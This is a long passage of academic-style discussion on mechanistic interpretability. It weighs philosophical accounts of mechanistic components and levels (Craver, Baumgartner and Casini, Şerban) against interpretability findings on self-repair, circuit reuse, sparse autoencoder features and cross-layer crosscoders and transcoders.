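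Language models often behave this way. The Backup Name Movers in the indirect-object circuit are an early example, from 2022. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes two later findings. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, partly made up for the loss of others, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs normally suppress the leading candidate for the next token. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to LayerNorm, the rescaling step before each reading of the stream, and partly to a few neurons whose suppression weakens after an ablation.

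Rescaling can produce some "repair" without any backup. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the model divides it by its length, 5, so the first entry becomes 0.6. If an ablation removes the 4, the length is 3 and the first entry becomes 1, so its effect grows even though the part that wrote it did nothing new.

This differs from recovery in an animal, which takes time. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finches that stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence one brain region, but recover after permanent damage to it. In a network, later layers process the altered stream in the same forward pass, so the measured effect of an ablation always includes their response.

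Some things that reduce the effect of an ablation are not backups, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 small that is. In the intact model, this head directly adds only 0.07 to the difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's. Removing the main Name Movers raised its contribution to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. The backup was thus already a minor component of the intact model. A head that added nothing until the ablation would be a component only of how the damaged model finds the name.

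*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights, which are already active in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the correct name and a later head subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Removing the first head also removes the later head's subtraction of 1.2, so the score falls by 1.8 instead of 3, and the difference can be mistaken for repair. In the indirect-object task, all seven heads that the paper's method could reach and that followed the predicted dose-response relation were counterweights.

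Both effects can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As it did so, the backup heads' net contribution grew, while the suppression from other heads faded and had almost disappeared by the tenth removal. When the paper instead removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads, the backups hardly responded or became slightly weaker. So the loss of that direct input doesn't explain why the backups contribute more after a full ablation.

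Heads that counteract other heads, such as the Negative Name Movers, are components of the mechanism that determines how strongly the model prefers one name. The heads they counteract are also components, and they contribute more than ablating them suggests.

Researchers can often find a redundant component by changing the experiment. Suppose two heads both supply the information for "Paris" and either is enough. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. Patching either head into the German run could restore "Paris", so an experiment that excites a component can succeed where one that inhibits it fails. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that had to remember a planned movement during a waiting period. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a region at the front of the brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did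 not recover before the waiting period ended.

Millière and Buckner note that researchers can switch off many attention heads with little effect on performance, which suggests that these heads are redundant or superfluous. Only a redundant head could be a component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that evidence can also come from outside the four conditions. Without removing anything, the researchers distinguished known backup heads from other heads by their attention to the correct name, averaged over 96 sentences. This measure scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

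### Structures that stay the same

Craver and colleagues' other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, the rider can't move the bicycle by pedalling. They count the bracket as a component even though nobody can drive the bicycle forward by "exciting" it, and a recording would show no change in it during pedalling.

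The weights of a trained network are like the bracket. Deleting the table that turns the final vector into scores would prevent the model from answering "Austin". But the table is the same whether the sentence mentions Dallas or Oakland, so recording it during the task would show no change. Critics attack the revised account partly over whether a set-up condition like this should also be called a "component".

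### What "between" means

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the revision gives up what made the original test valuable. They first argue that the revised top-down experiment no longer manipulates the whole. Tapping the worm changes the input but not the phenomenon, which is now a *relation* between taps and movements. Changing that relation would mean rewiring the worm. Likewise, giving a model a different sentence doesn't change how it responds to sentences, whereas retraining it does.

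They also object that a test that gives only a sufficient condition can never exclude anything. Craver had used mutual manipulability to exclude the rise in blood flow, and he judged explanations in neuroscience by whether they include all the components and nothing else. The objection matters for networks because GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and anyone describing a circuit has to justify leaving most of them out. Wang and colleagues did so by replacing the outputs of all the heads outside the circuit with average values at once. The four conditions do not include this experiment.

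Baumgartner and Casini mainly object that "causally between" could mean several things. It might only mean that a causal path runs from the input through the part to the output. Recording plus either bottom-up experiment would then be enough, and matching would have no purpose. But such a path may exist even if the input never affects the output through it. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below some threshold makes hair grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, it never makes hair grow by this route.

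Matching makes more sense if a component must be a step in a process that actually runs from input to output. Baumgartner and Casini use an example with two routes to show that the four conditions don't guarantee this. One route goes through a part Ω, which is on whenever the input is on, and the other goes through Φ, whose role depends on the background.

| Background | State of Φ | When the output is on |
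|---|---|---|
| 1 | On whatever the input | When Ω and Φ are both on |
| 2 | Independent of the input | When Φ is on |
| 3 | On when the input is on | When Ω is on |

An inhibiting experiment succeeds in background 1, because turning Φ off turns the output off. An exciting experiment succeeds in background 2, and recording succeeds in background 3. Φ is either on or off, so its values match. But the input doesn't affect the output through Φ in any background, because it affects Φ only in background 3, the only background where Φ doesn't affect the output.

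A network researcher could make this mistake by ablating a head on one set of prompts, steering it on another and recording it on a third. To avoid it, the researcher can run every experiment on the same prompts and require that the head's activity respond to the input on those prompts. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a stricter check: keep the background stable, hold the other route fixed, change the input and see whether the output still changes. This is hard to do in an animal, but in a network a researcher can repeat the same run exactly and hold every other component at its recorded value. The example therefore shows that the four conditions are not always sufficient, but careful experiments on networks can avoid the problem.

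The bracket raises a different problem. Pedalling doesn't affect it, so Baumgartner and Casini deny that it lies *causally* between pedalling and moving. Counting every standing condition for the process as a component would include the bracket, but also gravity and a moderate temperature. The natural way to keep the bracket and exclude gravity is to require that a component be part of the bicycle. But Craver and colleagues had dropped the requirement that X be part of S, and regarded this as an advantage. For networks, the requirement would be easy to restore, since a model's weights are part of it and the power supply is not.

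Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, No De-Coupling, which uses the problem that made the original test fail. If no cause can change a whole without also changing some of its parts, that link can define what a component is. Components are the members of a smallest set of parts such that every cause of a change in the whole also changes something in the set, whatever further causes anyone discovers. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps in different sets, and the bracket does not. Unlike the revised test, the theory can exclude things. However, no finite series of experiments can settle whether something is a component, because a cause that breaks the link might always be discovered later.

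In *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, Aizawa (2025) argues that the revised test is too narrow in another respect. It covers experiments that relate a part to the whole process, but scientists also use experiments within one level and combine the two kinds. Much of the evidence for the indirect-object circuit comes from experiments within one level, such as Wang and colleagues' finding that S-Inhibition heads change the queries of Name Movers. Aizawa proposes instead that scientists infer what something is composed of because this best explains their results. In a reply to the philosopher Max Kistler, *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa asks whether Craver and colleagues mean to describe scientific practice or only to list sufficient conditions.

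### Component of, or upstream of?

Şerban (2026) raises the most far-reaching objection in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*. She accepts that the revised test works, but argues that it works because it has reduced being a component to being a causal mediator, a middle step between a cause and its effect. On her view, the revision replaces a hierarchy of parts and wholes with a sequence in time. She finds that classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, establish mediation without any need to speak of components. She concludes that mechanistic explanations get their strength from skilled study of complex causal structures, not from a special relation between parts and wholes.

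Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, reaches a similar diagnosis and treats it as a reason to amend the account. If a mechanism is just the chain between its input and its output, each link can be replaced by a smaller chain, down to the simplest steps. "Higher levels" are then labels for stretches of one flat chain. Kistler finds this implausible because biologists manipulate and measure whole worms as well as neurons and molecules. He proposes that each intervention and measurement be specific to a level, such as a touch to the whole head or an electrode in a single neuron. Researchers would first establish the causal relations, then add the part-whole relation using the further fact that the neuron is inside the worm and active while the worm backs up.

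In a feedforward network, signals only run forward, so everything that contributes to an answer is upstream of it. Whether a contributor is also a component depends on where the phenomenon begins, as with the previous-token head. Williams and colleagues stress that finding a mechanism usually starts with describing the phenomenon, and here the description affects what the researcher must hold fixed. If the phenomenon begins with the text, the previous-token head passes the inhibiting test. If it begins with the stream that the induction head reads, the researcher must hold that stream fixed, and ablating the previous-token head changes nothing.

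This is the best evidence for Şerban's side. The experiment that separates components from upstream causes is itself a causal experiment, and the only other thing it requires is a choice of input and output. "Component of" relates a part, an input and an output, while "upstream of" relates only two things. Once the input and output are fixed, a component is whatever lies downstream of the input and upstream of the output, and there seems to be nothing left for a separate relation to explain.

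Craver's side can reply that reducing a relation to something else doesn't abolish it. The previous-token head, like layer 5 in the Dallas example, is upstream of the word the model produces but a component of the process that produces it. These are different relations to different things, even if the same experiments reveal both. Craver and colleagues therefore keep mechanistic levels, with the whole process above the activities that make it up.

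Kistler's requirement that the part be inside the whole can rule out things that pass causal tests. Suppose a language model sends a sum to a calculator program and uses the result in its answer. The calculator lies causally between the question and the answer, and it could pass all four of Craver and colleagues' conditions. It is a component of the process by which the user gets an answer, but not of what the model does, because it isn't part of the model. Making this distinction requires bringing back S, the whole whose parts are in question.

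Within a single forward pass, this extra requirement excludes very little, since everything between the text and the next token is inside the model. Şerban is therefore largely right about the evidence. An ablation or a patch shows that a head mediates between two points, and no further experiment is needed to show that it is a component of the process between them. But mediation alone is too weak a test in a network where nearly every head has some small effect on nearly every output. An account of a circuit also needs a measure of how much each head contributes, such as the 1% change that Wang and colleagues found for each of their 26 heads, and a reason for drawing the line where it does.

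## Do neurons, heads, circuits and whole models form a hierarchy of parts?

The series of neurons, attention heads, circuits and whole models mixes two hierarchies, one based on containment and one based on contribution, so each level isn't simply made up of the ones below it. In a transformer, heads don't contain neurons, since a layer's neurons are all in its MLP, next to the heads. Engineers build neurons and heads into a network, whereas researchers find circuits in a trained network by asking what contributes to a task.

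### Containment and contribution

The architectural tree shows which parts contain which. GPT-2 small contains 12 layers, each layer contains 12 heads and an MLP, each MLP contains 3,072 neurons, and each neuron has its own weights. Every part belongs to exactly one part above it, and the tree is the same whatever text the model processes.

The functional tree starts from one behaviour and includes only what contributes to it. Its items are activities, as in Craver's definition of mechanistic levels. The table compares the two trees for the earlier example, in which two heads in different layers make a model continue "red kite over red" with "kite".

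| | Architectural tree | Functional tree |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The model | Predicting "kite" |
| One step down | Layers | Marking position 2, attending to position 2, copying "kite" |
| Two steps down | Heads and MLPs | For the attending: forming the query and keys, comparing them, turning the scores into shares |
| Three steps down | Neurons, and the heads' tables of weights | Single multiplications and additions |

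The rows of the two trees don't correspond. The functional tree has no step for layers, and it lists attending and copying separately although one head does both. A head that doesn't contribute to this prediction appears in the architectural tree but not in the functional one.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also distinguish the architecture that programmers specify before training from the structure that a network learns. They think explanations should describe the learned structure. For them, a component can be any unit that serves a function in the system, including a circuit or a representation spread over many neurons.

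In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) also distinguishes two ways of dividing a system into parts. Structural decomposition goes by physical properties such as size and shape, and functional decomposition goes by what the parts do. He expects a complete explanation to combine the two. He lists neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation among the functionally relevant components of a deep network.

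This is a reasonable list of candidates, and a layer is a component of any behaviour it contributes to. But the list doesn't show which items are parts of which. A circuit typically includes only a few heads from each of several layers, so it isn't part of any one layer and doesn't contain a whole layer.

Rabiza says that the mechanisms of image classifiers form multilevel hierarchies. His example is convolution, in which small filters slide over a picture and produce maps of simple features. Repeated convolutions lead to the last layers, which classify the picture. But the convolutions come before those layers and aren't parts of them, so the example shows several stages of processing but only one level of parts below the whole model.

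### From neurons to circuits

The step from neuron to circuit works well in Kästner and Crook's main example, a circuit that detects curves. It is part of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the car detector. Cammarata and colleagues found that the circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. They grouped the neurons into families by what each responds to, then traced the connections back to the input. Simple edge filters feed detectors of line fragments, which feed detectors of lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors.

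They then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this description, and it responded to test images much as InceptionV1 did. This is good evidence for a short hierarchy, with curve detection at the top, the responses of the neurons in the middle, and the arithmetic inside each neuron at the bottom. The five layers are stages within the middle level.

These neurons may also do other things, which the experiment doesn't rule out. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can be a component of both curve detection and some different activity. It then has one place in the architectural tree but places in several functional trees.

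*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and finding the indirect object. When the units are heads and whole MLPs, the circuits overlap heavily because they consist largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons take up a much smaller fraction of the model, so two tasks could share an MLP while relying on different neurons inside it. An MLP can therefore be a component of the mechanism for addition without every neuron in it being one.

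### Parts that cross boundaries

Replacing neurons with features makes the step to circuits harder to describe, because a feature can span several neurons and share them with other features. In an invented example, two neurons have the values (2, 1) when the feature "Texas" is present and (1, 2) when the feature "a rhyme is due" is present. When both are present, the values add up to (3, 3). "Texas" accounts for 2 of the first neuron's 3 and the rhyme for 1, so setting that neuron to zero would damage both features. Only the share of each neuron's activity that comes from "Texas" contributes to naming a capital.

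Real features overlap much more than this. Rabiza reports that Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. That is about eight features per neuron, so most features can't have their own neurons.

Components in biology cross structural boundaries too. Craver's example is the synapse, which consists of parts of two nerve cells and the gap between them. It doesn't fit in a tree that divides a brain into cells and each cell into its parts, but it fits in a mechanistic hierarchy, where transmission across the synapse can be a component of forming a map of a maze, and the release and binding of neurotransmitter are components of transmission.

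The link between the two heads in "red kite over red" is a close counterpart. It includes the part of the earlier head that writes the mark, the stream at one position, and the part of the later head that forms the keys. It does not include the later head's copying of "kite", but passing on the mark is still a component of predicting "kite".

Forming the keys is then part of two larger activities, passing on the mark and attending to position 2. Similarly, a receptor is part of both a synapse and the receiving cell. So even the functional "tree" for a single prediction may not strictly be a tree, because its branches can share parts.

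The comparison is less exact for features. An anatomist can point to where a nerve cell ends, but nothing in the first neuron shows that "Texas" contributes 2 and the rhyme contributes 1. Only the pattern across both neurons, and how later layers respond to it, could show that there are two features.

### No agreed list of features

The values (3, 3) could also come from a single feature with the pattern (1, 1) at strength 3. Researchers have to choose between such descriptions, and they hoped to use sparse autoencoders to make the choice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of units that can't be divided further.

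To test completeness, they added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the model's activity. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already contained. For GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

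Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries describes a blue square with two active entries, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry. Since training penalises active entries, it favours the nine combinations even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

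To see whether real dictionaries contain such combinations, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a large dictionary instead of on the model's activity. It rewrote each entry as a sum of about four pieces on average, taken from a set of 2,304. An entry for Albert Einstein became a combination of science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's pieces, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

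Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and the pieces accounted for just 55% of the variation among the dictionary entries. Still, the result is a serious problem for the view that features are the lowest level of a hierarchy.

Splitting an entry into pieces doesn't reveal a lower mechanistic level either. The tests showed that the pieces partly reconstruct the entry and make sense to a reader, but not that the model uses "famous people" and "electricity" as working parts when it writes about Einstein. Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. The pieces would be at a lower mechanistic level only if they contributed to something the model does, and showing that would require experiments on the model's behaviour.

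### Heads that work in several circuits

Researchers agree on where one attention head ends and the next begins, but a head can be part of several circuits. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. In one, the model has to identify the indirect object. In the other, it reads a description of three objects of different colours and has to name the colour of one of them.

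Of the 32 heads that were most important for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) were important for both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and later heads copy the answer. The tasks differ mainly in what directs the copying heads' attention. For names, three inhibition heads direct it away from the repeated name. For colours, three other heads collect information about the object in question and direct it towards the object's colour.

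Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's circuit for judging whether one number is greater than another shares essentially no heads with its circuit for identifying indirect objects.

Craver's account can accommodate heads shared between circuits. Craver points out that a pyramidal cell may be a component in some activities of a hippocampus and not in others. Likewise, a copying head can be one level below naming an indirect object on one run and one level below naming a colour on another.

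The inhibition heads differ from the copying heads in this respect. They were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with output from a different input, the model's preference for the right colour rose by 1–3%. So the heads that help GPT-2 medium find a name do not help it find a colour.

### From circuits to models

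A model contains its circuits, which are subgraphs of it, but this doesn't put a circuit at a mechanistic level between the heads and the model. When the model names an indirect object, the heads' activities are components of the naming. If the circuit includes everything that contributes to the naming, then the circuit's running and the model's naming are the same process, so there are two levels, the naming and the heads' activities. The circuit's running becomes an intermediate level only if the naming contributes to something larger, such as completing a story.

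A task may also have more than one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words that ended by repeating the first five words. The model had to produce the word that had followed those five the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed set, and ran everything three times with fresh words each time. An automatic method then removed every connection between components that made little difference to the output, which produced 75 circuits.

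Most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words had nothing to do with how common the words were. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, compared with 38% for two circuits from the same band.

The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. The researchers took the connections common to all five sets of words and added those found for only one set. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other sets was 81–97% as large as the gain on the set the added connections came from, depending on the model.

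Suppose a model needs connection p and either q or r, which carry the same information. If the method tests q first, it removes q because the model still answers correctly without it, and then has to keep r. If it tests r first, it keeps q instead. The resulting circuits, {p, r} and {p, q}, both work but share only one of the three connections. Craver's definition of relevance allows for backups, so p, q and r are all components, but neither circuit includes all three.

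A researcher who runs the method once can therefore mistake one working subgraph for all the components. Repeating the search with different sets of words helps. The connections that appeared for most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The familiar pairing of previous-token and induction heads was almost entirely in the part shared by all the sets.

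The choice of unit also affects the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored each circuit once with only the selected connections intact and once with all the outgoing connections of every selected component intact. Keeping all the outgoing connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Merullo and colleagues compared heads and ran one search per task, so their figure of 78% doesn't measure how many connections the two tasks share.

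To check that their procedure can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and found that the circuits differed in function too. Their negative result covers connections between whole components, so it doesn't exclude differences between features inside a head or between positions in the text. Inputs do sometimes matter. In work they cite by Franco and colleagues, circuits for the indirect-object task fell into families according to how the sentence was worded.

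### Groups of circuits

Some heads seem to form units that are smaller than a circuit and that a model could use in several tasks. Merullo and colleagues propose one such unit, made up of the inhibition heads and the copying heads. GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and they suspected that it lacked a clear inhibition signal. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when they forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Three of these were the inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for indirect objects.

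The copying heads can evidently use an inhibition signal in either task. But the inhibition heads don't single out the wrong colours in an ordinary run, so this experiment fails the matching condition that Craver and colleagues set for components. The experiment is better evidence that the unit could serve the colour task than that it does. In the indirect-object task, where the signal arises without intervention, steering the copying heads looks like an intermediate level. This steering is a component of naming the indirect object, and the work of individual inhibition heads is a component of the steering.

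*CircuitTree* (2026) describes a hierarchy that researchers built themselves. They extracted circuits for single phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, from a classifier based on the speech model HuBERT. They then combined these circuits into a syllable classifier, in which recognising a phoneme is part of recognising a syllable. This shows that circuits can be components of larger mechanisms, but not that the original classifier combined them this way. Different phonemes also share 99.5% of the system's matrices, so their circuits are far from being separate blocks.

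*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) tentatively reports that circuits for natural-language tasks are more spread out and less modular than circuits for tasks with a clean mathematical definition. Natural-language tasks may therefore yield fewer clearly separated groups of components.

### One correct division, or several?

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should stop assuming there is a "One True Decomposition" of a network. They see this assumption in phrases such as a network's "true" features and "carving neural networks at their joints". Biologists can treat a nerve cell's firing as a single activity in one explanation and as a mechanism of opening and closing channels in another, and both explanations are mechanistic. Williams and colleagues apply the same idea to feature splitting, which seems like a failure only if one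 expects a single correct list of features.

Mechanisms within mechanisms can't be the whole answer, however. Leask and colleagues found that some entries in larger dictionaries combine several entries from smaller ones, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square", so neither dictionary is simply a finer version of the other. The coarse and fine features might be two levels of one hierarchy if larger dictionaries only split features into finer ones.

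For cases like this, Williams and colleagues also suggest explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system can require several models that cut across each other. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need to divide the model into different parts than someone who wants to detect deception. In Craver's biological example, Camillo Golgi, who stained nerve cells to see their shape, would have divided a cell into its visible structures. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who studied the cell's electrical pulse, would have talked about membranes, conductances and voltage gradients.

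Some divisions are still better than others. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and dividing a dog into four equal slices would do badly on all three.

Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They warn that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave good results. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds only to faces should check whether the network still carries the same information without it. One who finds a pattern across thousands of neurons should check whether a handful would be enough.

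Such checks have had mixed results. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron selective for what an animal's task involved and could still read that information from the remaining neurons. They also cite a study of artificial networks in which single units had a clear meaning and changing them changed the network's behaviour. Whether a neuron is the right unit may therefore depend on the behaviour being explained.

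They recommend reconsidering the choice of unit once the mechanism is better understood, to see what stays the same across conditions. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads carrying out a task changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed much the same. Gerasimov and colleagues found that separately trained sparse autoencoders learned different features, but the features occupied similar regions of the model's activity. Descriptions of particular heads or features may therefore hold across fewer conditions than descriptions of what they do together.

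Williams and colleagues' emphasis on goals is compatible with Hu and colleagues' emphasis on evidence. A researcher's goal helps determine which behaviour needs explaining and in how much detail. Experiments can then test whether a proposed unit contributes to that behaviour. If two ways of dividing the model both pass, as heads and the connections between heads might, the researcher can use either or both.

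### Why there is no single ladder

The evidence supports several short hierarchies, each for one behaviour. The hierarchy for curve detection is among the strongest, because researchers could read the weights and rebuild the circuit. The hierarchy for induction in very small transformers is about as well supported. For indirect objects in GPT-2, the hierarchy is well supported at the level of heads but leaves out what the MLPs contribute. Hierarchies whose lowest parts are features are less secure, since another dictionary might give different features.

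These hierarchies don't combine into a single hierarchy for the whole model, because a component's level depends on the behaviour being explained. An inhibition head is at a lower level than naming an indirect object, but not at a lower level than naming a colour correctly. A neuron and a head may both be one level below the same behaviour, though many diagrams would place the neuron lower because it is smaller.

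Kästner and Crook hope for explanations that capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. They picture this structure as one nested hierarchy, rather than several separate ones, with the system's overall behaviour at the top. For a language model, the obvious candidate for that behaviour is predicting the next token of any text. Nearly every head and neuron contributes to this prediction on some text, so the hierarchy would include almost the whole model.

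But this would still not give each part a fixed level. Activities such as finding a name, finding a colour and continuing a repeated phrase would come between predicting tokens in general and the smallest operations. Several of these activities would use the same heads, and different texts would involve different activities. A copying head might be two levels below the top when the model simply repeats a phrase, and three levels below when the copying is part of a longer procedure for choosing a name. A complete account of the model could include all of these hierarchies and show where they overlap, but the model as a whole would not have a single number of levels.

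## Can a single step of an algorithm be spread over several layers?

In the circuits for induction and indirect object identification, particular attention heads carry out each step, so each step can be located in one layer or a small range of layers. Other steps may be spread over several layers. Suppose that a direction in the residual stream represents "Texas". Layer 3 adds 0.6 along this direction, layer 4 adds another 0.5, and a unit in layer 5 outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 1. The total is 1.1, so the unit outputs 0.1. If either layer's contribution is removed, the total falls below 1 and the unit outputs nothing, so identifying the state takes both layers.

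Ablating either layer's contribution removes the entire response, so each layer seems responsible for all of it. Someone looking for the layer that identifies Texas would find two, although neither is enough alone.

### Why the residual stream allows this

The residual stream is a running total, so a contribution of 1.1 from one earlier layer has the same effect on layer 5 as 0.6 from one and 0.5 from another. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call the general case cross-layer superposition. It differs from ordinary superposition in that the neurons that combine to form a feature are in different layers instead of the same one.

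When what the later layer adds doesn't depend on the earlier one, the two layers could run in parallel, and a single wider layer could replace them. Two of GPT-2 small's MLPs, with 3,072 neurons each, would work like one MLP with 6,144. Lindsey and colleagues describe such layers as "almost parallel branches", with an extra connection that lets the earlier one influence the later one. They think a model might well use its layers this way if it has more layers than a computation has steps.

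### A sum or an organised whole

The 1.1 in the example is only a sum. If layers 3 and 4 swapped places, the total would be the same, and if layer 3 added half as much, the total would fall by exactly half of layer 3's original contribution. The 1.1 is therefore an aggregate by Wimsatt's tests, not a mechanism in Craver's sense.

The unit in layer 5 supplies the organisation through its threshold, which forms a small mechanism together with the two contributions. Because of the threshold, each contribution is a necessary member of a set that is sufficient for the response, so each meets Craver's working definition of a relevant part. If the unit passed on its input unchanged, its output would be the sum of the two contributions, 0.6 and 0.5, and there would be nothing to explain beyond the addition.

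The stream can reach 1.1 in other ways. Layer 4 might add five-sixths of whatever it reads along the "Texas" direction, without detecting anything about Texas itself. The stream would still go from 0 to 0.6 to 1.1, but layer 4 would be amplifying what layer 3 wrote. Swapping the layers would leave only 0.6, because layer 4 would have nothing to amplify. Alternatively, layer 3 might add the full 1.1 and layer 4 nothing, in which case the stream just carries the feature forward.

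Amplification is more organised than the joint case because the order of the layers matters, but it is also easier to describe as two steps, a cause in layer 3 and its effect in layer 4. The joint case is the best candidate for a single step in two layers, because neither layer's contribution depends on the other's. Researchers' tools for finding such steps detect features that are active together in several layers, and all three cases have such features.

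### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. If x_l is the activity at layer l, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths z from all the layers and uses it to approximate each of them:

z = ReLU(Σ E_l x_l + b), and x_l ≈ D_l z + b_l.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The tables E_l and D_l differ between layers, so a feature can point in one direction in layer 3 and another in layer 8. It counts as the same feature because it is active on the same inputs. Training reduces the sum of the errors over all layers and a penalty for each active feature, which grows with the lengths of that feature's vectors in the tables D_l.

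Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because it didn't need to store the same feature once per layer. But it needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss. In a random sample of 50 features, most were strongest in one layer and weaker before and after it. The decline was often gradual, and many features had substantial strength in most or all layers.

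A feature's spread across layers is weak evidence that those layers compute it jointly. Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there by default, so a feature that one layer produced could appear in every later layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most features drifted considerably from layer to layer, which suggests that the model does more than carry them forward. But they point out that a feature might form fully in one layer and be amplified in the next, and that it would take further work on the circuits to decide between these explanations.

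Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that even the spread can be misleading. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight points in the middle layers of four language models. They then zeroed one layer's activity at a time in the crosscoder's input and measured how much each feature changed. They scored each feature by adding up its changes and dividing by the largest one. If zeroing one layer changes a feature by 80% and zeroing each of two others changes it by 20%, the score is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. Scores range from 1, for a feature that depends on a single layer, to 8, for one that depends equally on all eight.

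The average was about 2. The same calculation using the lengths of the features' output vectors gave more than 7, which made the features look evenly spread across layers, although they mostly depended on one or two. Demou and colleagues made the tables for different layers share a common structure and randomly hid 5% of the layer inputs during training. With both changes, the average roughly doubled. Features with high scores responded to meanings, such as US states and cities (6.9), whereas a feature for digits scored 1.0.

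But the test measures what the *crosscoder* depends on, which may not match how the model builds the feature. Hiding layers rewards a crosscoder for reading the same information at several layers, and the residual stream can carry that information across several layers even if only one wrote it. The benefits also don't depend entirely on the spread. Even when no layers were hidden, the redesigned crosscoder's features sorted texts into categories better than an ordinary crosscoder's in all four models, although they were no more spread out in Pythia-410M, the model for which the paper plots the spread scores.

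### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. In the example, a single "Texas" feature could read the stream at layer 3 and contribute 0.6 to the predicted MLP output at layer 3 and 0.5 at layer 4.

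Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed this tool in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for the graphs used in the Dallas study. They trained it to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs while keeping few features active. In an 18-layer model, they replaced every MLP with a transcoder of 10 million features. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions.

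Paths through the graphs also became shorter. In two graphs for the same prompt, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. One important reason is that the cross-layer version merges chains of amplification, in which similar features activate each other in turn. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1.

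Several layers may have to add to a feature just to keep it readable. In many models, the stream's vector grows longer from layer to layer, and the model rescales it before each reading. If the vector's length doubles and a feature's contribution stays the same, the next layer reads the feature at half its former strength. One could regard the additions in separate layers as components of a single activity, keeping "Copenhagen" available. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly treats the separate versions that per-layer tools find as conceptually the same computation.

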